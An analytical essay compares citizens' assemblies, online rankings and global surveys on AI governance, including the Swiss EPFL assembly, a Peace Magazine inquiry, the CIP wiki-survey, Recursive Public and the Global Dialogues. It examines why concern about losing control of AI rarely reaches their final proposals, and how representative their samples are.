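On Sunday they heard again from Salathé and from Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss organisation. They worked in small groups to write down issues that mattered to them, then presented these to everyone and held a preference vote, which left eight clusters.

Two weeks later, participants reduced the eight clusters to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. Five working groups each took one cluster and wrote two objectives for it. On the last day, 16 November, they turned the objectives into proposals, some addressed to society and some to policymakers. The whole assembly debated these, settled disagreements by vote, and edited the final wording on a large screen. The organisers published the 20 proposals in February 2026 without vote counts, so readers cannot tell which votes were close.

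Participants therefore had much more control over the agenda than in most consultations, but they depended on the organisers for information. The organisers' list of speaker topics includes neither loss of control nor extinction. Salathé also had an institutional interest in the subject, and one proposal is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example of a recipient.

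In an exit survey, 39 participants gave EPFL's team an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. The score is better evidence that the presentations were neutral in tone than that their content was balanced, because people new to a subject notice a speaker pushing an opinion more easily than a missing topic. Participants also reported a more favourable view of AI by the end, as did participants in Stanford's deliberative polls.

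### What worried people, and what they proposed

The survey asked how concerned people were about six possible problems. The table shows the share who were very or extremely concerned about each problem, and the assembly's proposals most closely related to it.

| Problem | Concerned | Closest proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking and cyberattacks | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime and courses on avoiding scams |
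| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | A label for work made by humans, with proof of origin |
| Loss of privacy and misuse of data | 65% | Courses on data protection, and an independent body to audit good practice |
| AI systems that become too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | None |
| Job losses from automation | 59% | Retraining, changes to unemployment insurance, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses |
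| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | None that names bias, though the audit body might cover it |

The fourth item, uncontrollable AI, is the only one whose wording describes a long-range risk, and even here some respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot that misbehaves. It worried slightly more people than unemployment did, but the report's list of main findings and the EPFL news article *AI, good servant, bad master* both omit it, going directly from privacy at 65% to jobs at 59%.

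The lead of four points could be chance, but another question shows a much larger difference. Respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Data protection came first at 68% of respondents, followed by ethical guidelines and transparency at 41% and the prevention of "uncontrolled or dangerous AI" at 40%. The report gives only the share of all answers for the remaining options, but the same conversion puts the prevention of unemployment and support for workers at about 17% of respondents. The word "dangerous" makes the third option vaguer than the item about worry, since it could include faulty medical software. Still, respondents could choose only two priorities, so their choices are less likely to reflect casual agreement than answers to a question about concern.

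The assembly's order was very different. Work became one of its five issues, with proposals for the income and dignity of people who lose their jobs. The other four were the role of the state, public education and access, the traceability of human and AI work, and responsible practices. None of the assembly's issues, objectives or proposals was specifically about loss of control.

The preamble comes closest to the subject. In it, participants describe AI as a "good servant, bad master", reject AI that makes decisions in their place, and want limits on the autonomous decision-making of AI systems. But the surrounding text is about dependence and human relationships, so participants were probably thinking more of people handing their choices to a machine than of a machine taking control against their will. The introduction to the report on EPFL's website, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, describes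 "meaningful human control" as one of three things at the centre of the proposals, but that description fits the preamble better than the proposals themselves.

### Where the worry about control went

If the 40 participants resembled the survey respondents, about 25 arrived very or extremely concerned about uncontrollable AI. A random draw of 40 would rarely include fewer than 19 people with that level of concern. A large share of the group therefore probably held this concern, yet the assembly made no proposal about it.

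One possible reason is that the survey named the danger, whereas the assembly started from participants' own ideas. Polls on extinction show a similar drop when respondents must think of AI themselves. The speakers' choice of topics would have added to this effect, because participants heard in detail about data security and regulation but apparently little about how an AI system might escape control.

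Some problems are also easier to write proposals about than others. Most people can imagine a police task force or a retraining fund, but someone who wants Switzerland to prevent uncontrolled AI has to decide what a Swiss official would do, which is difficult even for specialists. In the survey, 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled AI as a priority for Switzerland, which counts against the explanation that participants felt it was a matter for the United States and China.

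Or participants may have become less worried as they learned more. Nobody asked them the original six questions again, so the more favourable view of AI in the exit survey can't show whether fear of losing control fell. Bias also disappeared from the proposals, although half of the survey respondents were concerned about it. The process evidently dropped some near-term worries too, so it would be wrong to conclude that it screened out catastrophe in particular.

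The comparison can't show what French-speaking Switzerland would think after four days of study. The 40 participants were too few to estimate public opinion, and they had volunteered twice. The survey and the assembly also measured different things. A survey respondent could rate all six problems as extremely concerning in under a minute, while assembly participants had to agree on five issues and a handful of proposals for each.

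### An inquiry that began with the danger

In the same month, a much smaller group discussed AI risk specifically. Project Save the World, connected with the Canadian *Peace Magazine*, invited its members to five weekly online meetings from late October 2025. Participants promised to read articles and watch videos by AI specialists beforehand. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of the last meeting, describes the group as a good example of how citizens' assemblies work, but the group did not select its participants by lottery. Fifteen people paid to register, and eight took part in the final session. They included a Russian energy executive living in Uzbekistan, a Californian naturalist and an Indian engineer who had walked across 51 countries for peace.

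The moderator, Metta Spencer, began by asking whether AI poses a serious threat to humanity. Nobody said no, though two participants stressed that the danger depends on how people design and use AI. Alexey Prokhorenko, an interpreter, thought even a risk of 2% or 5% would be unacceptable.

Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) lists nine policies that the group says it adopted by consensus. On catastrophe, the group asks developers to give AI systems basic goals that put human wellbeing first. This draws on computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for systems that keep deferring to human preferences and avoid irreversible actions. The group also wants global regulation, with monitoring and penalties, that starts from "red lines" proposed at the United Nations in 2025. Ideally, it would pause AI development until designers can make the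 necessary changes, but calls this "unrealistic" for practical and economic reasons.

In the final meeting, participants disagreed about whether a pause in AI development could work. Rose Dyson, a Canadian scholar, doubted that the group's recommendations could work without one. Nitin Sonawane, the engineer, thought countries might manage a pause if they cooperated. Konstantin Samoilov, the energy executive, considered a pause useless because development would continue in secret, and Brian von Herzen, an Australian scientist, didn't expect Chinese companies to stop. All four accepted that AI poses a serious threat. People who recognise a danger may still decline to support a strong measure against it because they doubt it would work.

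The inquiry also made recommendations on near-term harms, the first of which concerns energy and natural resources. The group wants laws to stop data centres from taking water and power that people and ecosystems need, and it wants the centres to use renewable energy as far as possible. Spencer had not asked about this subject. Dyson raised it while answering the question about AI escaping human control, and Spencer agreed that she should have included it.

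On jobs, the second item, the group recommended only vigorous action on the economic effects of unemployment as they arise, and did not say who should take it. During the discussion, several members had preferred retraining to a guaranteed income, which they thought would discourage work, but Sonawane had argued that retraining everyone in Africa and Asia would be impractical. The final text, which a committee wrote after the meeting, does not mention this disagreement.

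The list therefore shows that people who meet to discuss AI risk can take catastrophe seriously and still consider electricity and unemployment. It is poor evidence of what a cross-section of the public would recommend, because members chose to join and Spencer, the moderator, may have influenced their views. When only one member had answered her question about a pause, she explained at length why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off, and the others answered after that. She also suggested a permanent global citizens' assembly on AI, then remarked that a moderator should not put forward her own proposal. The last two recommendations were about such an assembly.

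### Which decisions suit an assembly

Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indications of how people would judge different rules. Nenad Stojanović, a professor at the University of Geneva and co-founder of Demoscan, argues that a citizens' assembly, by contrast, turns intuitive opinion into considered judgement by giving participants time, relevant information and a neutral setting. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that an assembly should decide every question about AI.

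Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that people often combine under the name of AI governance.

| Task | Is an assembly suitable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk it will accept | Yes | It is a judgement about shared purposes, and participants can take their time |
| Diagnose a technical incident | No | It needs speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information |
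| Respond to an emergency | Only by setting limits beforehand | Officials must act fast, but within limits that the public has helped to set |
| Review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately | Yes | Participants can compare what officials did with accepted norms |

Xiyue's example of the first task is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which worked out policies to meet a long-term emissions target that France had already set, and considered who would bear the cost. There is no such agreed starting point for AI catastrophe, and the objection from technical uncertainty is most serious here.

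Prokhorenko's remark shows the appeal and the limits of the division. Whether a 2% chance of catastrophe is acceptable is a question about values, and an interpreter is as entitled to answer it as a programmer. But a rule such as "stop if the risk exceeds 1%" can't be applied unless someone can estimate the risk, and AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment range from almost zero to well above 10%. Leon Kosals, a professor in the same inquiry, similarly thought that participants did not know enough to answer, and that even the best-informed people who wanted to stop AI had no workable way to do so.

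A defender of assemblies can reply that elected politicians are in the same position. They don't calculate the risk of a nuclear accident either, but decide what to do after hearing specialists disagree. An assembly could also decide who bears the burden of proof. It might require a company to convince independent experts that a system is safe before release, or let the company proceed until somebody demonstrates a danger. That choice matters most when nobody knows the probability of harm, and it is largely a question of values. The reply works well for a choice between two general rules, but less well for the details of a safety test, where a mistake about the technology could make the rule useless.

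Davies goes further in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, arguing that the evidence clearly shows public participation can succeed in highly technical, high-stakes international debates. The examples show that ordinary people can follow such a debate and produce coherent recommendations. It is much harder to establish whether the recommendations were good, and most accounts of success come from people who organise or promote these exercises, including Davies.

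An assembly is too slow to manage an incident in which damage spreads within hours, so Xiyue proposes involving it beforehand. For example, participants could consider whether a government may order a company to shut down a widely used system on suspicion alone, and how long the order may last before a court reviews it. They would have to weigh the danger of leaving the system running against the harm a shutdown would do to hospitals and businesses that rely on it. Officials would still face incidents that nobody had foreseen, as they do under every emergency law.

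The other difficulty is that the technology changes while people deliberate. The Swiss participants thought AI might be developing too fast for politics. Connected by Data put together its People's Panel in six weeks, so an assembly need not take years, but even a quick one can base its advice on what a system could do last month. Advice about values, such as who should be liable for a disaster, should last longer because it doesn't depend much on which model is newest. A list of safe uses might be out of date by the time the organisers publish it.

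Xiyue argues for letting assemblies review past decisions, but to judge whether a company or regulator acted properly in an incident, participants would need to know what it knew at the time. Some of that information could be commercially secret or useful to attackers, which is also why Xiyue would keep assemblies away from technical diagnosis. A smaller group with security clearance could examine the evidence and report to the assembly, but the assembly would then have to trust that group.

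The division of tasks seems sensible, though questions about acceptable risk are harder to separate from technical ones than it implies. The Swiss assembly did not really test this division, because participants discussed values and recommended institutions, but nobody asked them how much risk they would accept or what benefits they would give up to reduce it.

### The campaign for a citizens' track

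Most national assemblies can do little about a system that a foreign company builds, which is one reason to involve citizens internationally. In 2023, the People's Panel recommended a global governing body that includes citizens. A year later, a Connected by Data report, *global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence*, set out five possible models for a global assembly. In one, citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports.

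In 2026 several organisations began a campaign for a "citizens' track". Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes an early online workshop with the Swiss foreign ministry and the ISWE Foundation, which works on public participation. The participants took lessons from a similar track on climate that began at COP30, the UN climate conference of 2025.

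The campaign published its main paper on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a three-part plan in which communities would hold their own assemblies, international bodies would invite public views, and formal "docking points" would connect the two. At a docking point, officials would have to hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. This addresses a common failure of consultation, in which participants make recommendations that no decision-maker has agreed to read.

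An accompanying case book covers more than 80 participatory exercises on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. Consultation on AI is already common, but these figures do not measure how often it changed a decision, which the docking points are meant to improve.

Davies claims that participation can also break deadlocks between governments and companies. This is the campaign's most ambitious claim and probably the hardest to support. An assembly can tell governments what a varied group of people would accept, but it can't make two rival governments trust each other. An assembly might still help a government that already wants an agreement to defend it at home.

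The track could bring concern about catastrophe into international talks, and its paper lists safety among the things AI may be out of line with. However, the campaign particularly emphasises communities that AI affects. Residents of a neighbourhood with facial recognition cameras can describe living with them, but nobody has yet experienced an AI catastrophe. Assemblies of affected communities will therefore probably concentrate on present harms unless organisers add long-range risk to the briefing.

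For now the Citizens' Track on AI is a proposal with a growing list of supporters. *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) reports on a July workshop in Geneva about how to bring the track into the UN dialogue and the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027. The track's website advertised further workshops in September, online and in the United States, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The briefing materials chosen for that toolkit could matter more for long-range risk than how the track connects to the UN dialogue and the summit.

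### A European panel on democracy

The European Commission already connects citizens and officials more directly, by organising panels of randomly selected people from all 27 member states and receiving their recommendations itself. The most recent panel, on democratic resilience, ended on 22 November 2026, and AI was one of its main topics.

Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026) reports that the Sortition Foundation and local partners knocked on doors in 150 randomly selected places, and that a lottery among those interested produced a group balanced by gender, education, occupation and type of area. Door-to-door recruitment may reach people who would ignore a letter. About 150 citizens then met for three weekends between September and November, two in Brussels and one online. Portfolio's *Brüsszel a demokrácia védelméről kérdezett, az európaiak az üres lakásokat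 is megadóztatnák* (2026) reports that organisers reserved a third of the seats for people aged 16 to 29, to give the young more weight.

Participants made 23 recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists AI among the subjects discussed, alongside technological sovereignty, safe social media and reliable information. The recommendations on technology belong to a group about information. According to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*, this group calls for citizens to have trustworthy information and safe online spaces, learn to recognise manipulation, and benefit from new technologies whose risks are properly managed. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission will use the recommendations in its work on the European Democracy Shield,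 an existing initiative to protect democracy.

In these summaries, AI appears mainly as a problem of manipulation and misinformation. This focus would be expected from a panel on democracy, since false information already affects elections. "Managing risks" could include loss of control, but the phrase is too general to count as a reference to it.

Participants went somewhat beyond the set subject. They decided that people who struggle to pay for housing have little energy for public life, so they suggested taxing empty homes and limiting how many homes one person or company can own. They also voted on whether to name irregular migration as a threat to democracy. The majority voted against it, and a footnote records the disagreement. Participants can evidently stretch an agenda a long way when they know a subject from daily life or constant political argument, but few people know about loss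 of control over AI from either source.

Organisers can also deliberately exclude a frightening subject. The Brussels Times' *'An eye-opener': EU citizens are prepared for everything* describes an earlier European panel on preparing for crises. The panel made recommendations on warning systems but hardly mentioned war, despite Russia's invasion of Ukraine. One of its expert advisers suggested that war was perhaps "out of scope" so that it would not take all the attention. The organisers of an AI assembly might leave out extinction for the same understandable reason. If they do, they should state the exclusion when they publish the recommendations.

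## Online ranking of AI risks and the Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, which experiments with public input into technology, held a wiki-survey on AI safety in June 2023 and described it in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond to them. Respondents in a wiki-survey only vote between pairs of statements, and every statement stays in the ranking however badly it does. Members of a citizens' assembly have to agree on a few proposals, which can leave out a worry that many of them share.

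### How the ranking worked

The organisers recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, and gave them two weeks to vote on statements. Each statement completed a sentence about what the participant wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". The organisers wrote the first 92 statements. Participants suggested more, and the organisers kept 44 of these after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and off-topic remarks, bringing the total to 136.

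The survey ran on All Our Ideas, a platform that Salganik's team started at Princeton. The platform scores each idea using all the votes cast, according to the Citizens Foundation's web page *Wiki surveys*. The Collective Intelligence Project bases its "priority score" on a statement's wins and losses. For example, a statement that wins 60 of its 80 contests has a 75% share of wins, or 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. If its rivals were typical, a voter will choose it over a randomly picked statement about three times in four. If most of its rivals were unpopular, 75 is too high, and a statistical model like Salganik and Levy's would correct for that.

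A score is also less certain when it is based on fewer contests. A statement that wins 6 of 8 also scores 75, but with a margin of error of about 30 points instead of 9 or 10. The organisers' account does not give the total number of votes. If each participant had voted 20 times, the average statement would have appeared in about 294 contests, with a margin of 5 or 6 points. The top five statements scored 67, 66, 64, 64 and 63, so under that assumption their order could easily be due to chance.

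### Governance above any single risk

The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, which they ranked by average score. The category sizes add up to 166, so some statements apparently belong to more than one category.

| Rank | Category | Statements | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 | Whether people monitor and control AI systems |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 | Whether people know how the systems work |
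| 3 | Governance | 32 | Regulation, transparency, who is accountable |
| 4 | Misuse | 19 | Scams, hacking, disinformation, weapons |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Accuracy and reliability |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | Systems that take over or develop survival instincts |
| 7 | Ecosystem | 6 | Monopolies and arms races |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 | Unequal treatment of different groups |
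| 9 | Social and economic | 21 | Jobs, inequality, democracy, environment |
| 10 | Legality | 5 | Copyright and compliance with the law |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 | Privacy, toxicity, child safety |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 | Critical thinking, literacy, creativity |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 | Mental and social health |
| 14 | Accessibility | 9 | Who can use AI and whom it affects |
| 15 | Non-interference | 3 | Fear of heavy-handed regulation |

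The highest-scoring statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second. A proposal to drop regulations and disclaimers and let AI "run wild" scored lowest, at 20.

The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people are more concerned about good governance than about specific risks. The ranking supports this, although governance statements have an advantage in this kind of vote. A voter who fears fraud and a voter who fears extinction can both choose "oversight" over a statement about biased hiring, but each would vote for only one kind of risk statement. A general statement can therefore beat every specific one even if each voter's main concern is a specific danger.

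Participants wrote all five of the top statements. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 330. One likely reason is that the participants' statements are broad. The third-placed statement combines fact-checking, the detection of hate speech and planned violence, and a refusal to answer harmful questions, so anyone who liked one of these had a reason to choose it. The fourth is only that AI should help people and not hurt them, which is hard to vote against. Participants' statements may also have entered the survey later and received fewer votes, in which case more of them would land near the top or bottom of the ranking by chance.

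The ranks of individual statements also depend on small differences in wording. A statement about AI being "used to spread misinformation" ranked 8th out of 136, but one about AI being "used for disinformation" ranked 35th. Specialists distinguish the two terms by intent, but most voters probably saw little difference between them. The category averages are more reliable than the rank of any one statement, at least for the larger categories.

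### Where the long-range risks ranked

The "Advanced AI" category, which covers systems that take over or develop survival instincts, ranked sixth of 15. Four of the 15 categories concern ways of governing AI. It ranked third among the 11 categories of risk, behind misuse and inaccuracy. Discrimination and the category that includes job loss ranked lower. The organisers do not mention this in their headline findings or recommend a specific evaluation for "Advanced AI", although they list "power-seeking" behaviour in an appendix as something developers could test for.

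This is a stronger result for long-range risk than most polls have produced. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, far more Americans were very concerned about AI replacing jobs than about extinction. Some of the difference may come from how the statements were grouped. The social and economic category combined jobs with about 20 other statements, on subjects such as GDP and the environment, and dull statements about GDP could have lowered its average. Comparing "AI does not take over" directly with "AI does not take our jobs" would be more informative than comparing the averages.

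Long-range concerns may also have contributed to other categories. The misuse category includes biological weapons, and some people who voted for oversight may have had runaway AI in mind. But the statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" scored 35, the third-lowest score. In a poll earlier that month, most Americans had agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which also puts AI alongside nuclear war. People can agree with that comparison when asked about it alone and still prefer almost any other statement when they have to choose. They may also accept that the danger is comparable but dislike the remedy, since regulating AI like nuclear weapons would end ChatGPT as a consumer product.

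The rules for removing statements also affected the result. The organisers excluded suggestions they could not act on, giving the example that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". This made sense for a project meant to help companies design tests, but it kept calls to stop AI development out of the ranking, however many people supported them. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone might well want development to stop. The opening phrase about "making AI safe" also implies that somebody will build it.

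### Whether over-reliance is a near-term worry

The conclusion of the exercise depends on whether the top statement, about reliance on systems that people don't understand, is classified as a near-term or a long-range risk. Americans put the loss of control first if it is long-range, but if it is near-term, long-range risk came well down the list.

Six participants met OpenAI staff at a roundtable and explained what over-reliance meant to them. One woman who used ChatGPT every day feared that people would stop thinking critically, just as they stopped memorising routes once they had GPS. Others worried that users would trust wrong answers. These are near-term harms, as are nearly all the consequences the Collective Intelligence Project lists, such as poor decisions, false information, loss of skills and confusion over who is responsible.

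Another participant worried that AI models would become better than people at every decision, that governments would rely on them, and that people would "lose control over our life". He added that the result might be an improvement, which scared him too. His fear is close to a long-range risk because it depends on much more capable AI and ends with people unable to influence their own future, even though they would have given AI control willingly. It also resembles a common argument among specialists that people cannot safely hand power to systems whose inner workings nobody can explain.

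The ambiguity is partly about who fails to understand. The organisers say in their summary that neither the public nor researchers fully understand these systems, but the statement that people voted on does not mention researchers. If only users lack this understanding, better explanations would help, and the organisers recommend them. If even the designers can't explain what a model is doing, better explanations won't be enough, and the remedy would be scientific progress or a delay in putting AI in charge of important decisions.

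The statement counts as a near-term worry under the cautious rule for ambiguous items, because its wording describes no catastrophe. The rest of the ranking partly supports this, but it also suggests that most voters did not have the roundtable's favourite explanation in mind. Statements about critical thinking and other mental skills came only 12th, while the one about understanding came second, so most voters probably just wanted to know what they were using. Organisers could check this by replacing the statement about understanding with two statements, one about users who trust chatbots too much and one about systems that even their makers cannot explain.

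### Recursive Public and the limits of consensus

In a pairwise survey, participants vote for one option over another. On Polis, another online platform, they see one statement at a time and choose to agree, disagree or pass, so everyone can support any number of statements. They can also add their own. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports on a pilot that used Polis to ask what AI governance should deal with. The think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute ran the pilot with a grant from OpenAI.

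An international group first proposed priorities for AI governance. The organisers then asked a youth group and a group in Taiwan a narrower question: what principles should guide AI on subjects that involve both human rights and local culture or law, such as women's rights, and should its answers vary by country? The table shows how many statements reached 70% and 90% agreement.

| Group | Subject | Statements | At least 70% | At least 90% |
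|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Priorities for governance | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| Youth | Universal principles or local variation | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Taiwan | Universal principles or local variation | 75 | 43 | 2 |

Devine and colleagues infer that consensus on broad questions may break down when people face narrower decisions. This is plausible, and a meeting of about 40 people in Taiwan illustrates it. Most participants agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, then argued over who should. They also mostly agreed that users should be able to switch between kinds of output, but disagreed on whether a model should adapt to each country at all.

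The figures overstate the drop in agreement, because the organisers deliberately sent contentious subjects to the later stage. Different people also took part, and the youth and Taiwanese groups gave very different results on the same question. The youth group did reach a fairly clear majority on whether ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights in different countries, with 79% of those who took a side rejecting the idea.

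Some of the initial consensus rests on very few votes. To map the international group's ideas, analysts kept statements with more than five votes if over 75% of those votes were on one side, so five votes out of six would be enough. If opinion on a statement were evenly divided, at least five of six random voters would still agree about 22% of the time. Many statements far exceeded this minimum. For example, the statement that global regulation should involve civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers had 83 votes in favour and 4 against.

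The international group was also far from representative of the world's population. Organisers recruited through newsletters, social media and professional contacts, including the London branch of the effective altruism movement. About half of participants were in Britain, half worked in or around AI, and roughly 65% were men. Devine and colleagues defend this because they aimed to hear from everyone with a stake in the subject. The approach is useful for gathering ideas, but people who work in the same field and read the same newsletters may agree more readily than the public would.

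None of the nine groups of ideas the analysts identified was mainly about extinction or the loss of human control. The closest were about international governance and the AI arms race between countries. Participants broadly rejected a global AI agency and plans to put all development under one company or state, which some people had proposed with human-level AI in mind. They did support a permanent international forum. Geopolitics, security and international governance divided participants more than digital rights or conservation did.

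Nearly everyone would probably agree that AI should stay under human control. A government acting on this principle would have to decide which systems to restrict, who may inspect them, and whether to accept a slower economy or trust a rival country to do the same. Broad agreement on the principle does not show how people would answer those questions, so a campaigner who quotes 90% support for a principle should not present it as support for a particular treaty.

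### How the Global Dialogues work

Both of these exercises took place once, and one covered only Americans. The Global Dialogues aim to question people around the world regularly. A 2024 pilot asked 1,243 people forty questions about their lives, their culture, and their hopes and fears for the future of AI, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP Q3 Update*. The organization's *2024 Annual Report* adds that the questions came in eight languages and included scenarios. It puts the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1–2 million and of a global assembly at over $10 million, and says the pilot was 10 to 100 times cheaper. But the cheaper format lacks the balanced briefing, expert sessions and control group of the Stanford forums.

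Prolific recruits the participants, as it did for several of the studies of extinction risk. It says it provides 1,000 participants from over 70 countries every two months. The sampling is purposive, meaning that organisers choose people to fill targets instead of drawing them at random from a population.

According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, participants spend between 15 minutes and an hour on Remesh, a platform for large online conversations. They choose answers from a list for some questions and answer others in their own words, then vote on what other participants have written. Ovadya (2023), in *‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems*, calls this "generative voting", because participants write the options as well as vote on them. This method allows open answers while measuring how many people share each view. The organisers write the questions,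 but any partner can propose one, so a campaign group concerned about extinction could try to put it on the agenda.

Organisers can use the votes to calculate how many people in each country, age group or religion agree with an answer. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) uses "bridging-based ranking", which favours answers that different groups support over answers that are popular with only some groups. One simple version ranks each answer by its support in the group that likes it least. For example, 95% of Europeans and 35% of Asians might agree with one answer, while 62% and 60% agree with another. If the groups are the same size, the first answer has the higher average, 65% to 61%, but the second ranks higher under the bridging rule, 60% to 35%.

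Bridging is useful for choosing a policy that has to work everywhere, but it is a poor way to detect an unusual fear. An answer about human extinction that one group found convincing and another thought silly would rank near the bottom. Bridging also favours vague answers, as one would expect from the Polis results. To find out whether anyone is worried about catastrophe, analysts would do better to look at the divisive answers or count how many people mention it.

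### What people said about the future

The 2025 rounds involved more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* groups the findings under usage, trust and perception. Most of the findings it highlights concern life with today's chatbots, and none is about extinction or the loss of control. About two-thirds of participants used AI for emotional support at least monthly, and 87% feared that children could become emotionally dependent on it. Although 55% expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, 53% thought it would improve their community's wellbeing and only 23% thought it would make things worse.

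Participants trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. The participant at the OpenAI roundtable was afraid that governments would hand decisions to machines, but those who agreed seem open to it. Their answer may reflect distrust of their politicians more than confidence in AI. Someone who would welcome AI decisions is unlikely to see the transfer of power as a catastrophe, so a question about "losing control" could miss a change that a third of participants might accept.

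The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on the eighth round, in 2026, which asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about the wealth that AI might create. Participants imagined that AI handles most tasks and chose between two societies. In one, everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions. In the other, everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central. More people chose guaranteed jobs (52%) than guaranteed income (39%). Those who chose jobs mostly mentioned purpose, identity and the company of others, while those who chose income wanted to do meaningful things without having to earn a living from them.

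The scenario would require AI far more capable than today's, but it does not describe a long-term risk, because both societies guarantee that people will be looked after. It omits the frightening possibility that machines do nearly all the work and their owners have no reason to share the proceeds. Respondents who thought this more likely than either society could say so only in the comments. The answers show what people value in work but give very little evidence of whether they expect to have any power once AI can do it.

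Answers varied by region, as the table shows.

| Question | All participants | Regional differences |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income | 52% jobs, 39% income | North America was closest, at 47% to 41% |
| Main reason to share AI wealth | 46% because AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% to make up for lost jobs | Lost jobs led narrowly in Europe (41% to 39%), and clearly in the Middle East and North Africa (50%) |
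| Whether AI's benefits will reach one's own region | – | Sub-Saharan Africa was the most hopeful, with 80% saying it was likely |
| More money or less work | – | Wealthier regions preferred less work, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa more money |

Groups differed most over reasons. Some people preferred guaranteed jobs because they thought a guaranteed income would lead to boredom, violence and loss of meaning. Only 10% of Buddhist participants agreed with one such answer, compared with 74% of participants in Western Asia. However, organisers who compare dozens of groups and publish the widest gaps will tend to pick small groups with unusual results. In a group of 30, for example, the margin of error around a 50% result is about 18 points.

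Participants' preferred remedy also changed with the question. Asked what they wanted for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. Asked how a global fund should deliver its money, 67% chose cash sent directly to people and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, and 56% of participants distrusted their government. The later question also tied public services to government grants, which may have affected the answers. As in Recursive Public, agreement on an aim did not reliably predict people's views on how to achieve it.

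### Whether a thousand people online resemble the world

The 2025 summary calls the participants a representative sample of the globe. The organisers' note on the 2026 round, however, describes it as a structured dialogue, not a nationally representative poll. It reports that 67% of participants were under 35 and that participants as a whole were disproportionately urban and active online. Almost all (98%) encountered AI at least weekly, and more than half used it daily. A farmer without a reliable internet connection could not take part, though AI may well change the price of his crops. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) criticises the assumption that surveys like these can capture diverse perspectives, and gives the Collective Intelligence Project as one example.

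*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) measures how closely a sample matches the world's population. It compares each group's share of the sample, pᵢ, with its share of the world's population, qᵢ. The score is 1 − ½Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If half the world lived in cities but 80% of a sample did, the score would be 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7, meaning that 30% of the sample would have to be replaced with people living outside cities for the shares to match.

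Across seven rounds, the Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 when the groups combined country, gender and age. Hadfield and Konya's scale rates anything below 0.4 as poor. A thousand people can't fill nearly 2,700 groups in the right proportions, so the highest achievable score was about 0.79, and the dialogues reached 43% of it. Hadfield is connected to the project through the Collective Intelligence Project and Konya through Remesh, which makes the low score more credible. The eighth round scored lower, at 0.30, based on figures the Collective Intelligence Project publishes for 904 of that round's participants.

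The World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs, averages only 0.20 on the same measure with about 58,000 participants per wave. It interviews similar numbers of people in large and small countries, which lowers its score for representing humanity as a whole. But this also allows much better comparisons between countries, so the low score doesn't make the survey a worse guide to opinion.

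Analysts can give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the results less precise. After weighting by country and by urban or rural residence, an average Global Dialogues round is as precise as a random sample of about 102 people, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. Weighting raises the margin of error from 3 points to almost 10. With so small an effective sample, the 13-point lead of guaranteed jobs over guaranteed income could be due to chance, although this is less likely because nearly every region showed the same preference.

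Weighting also assumes that the people in each group are typical of it. A 25-year-old woman in Lagos who takes paid surveys counts as a perfect match for other women her age in Nigeria, even if she uses AI every day and most of them have never used it. The index can't detect this, as Hadfield and Konya acknowledge.

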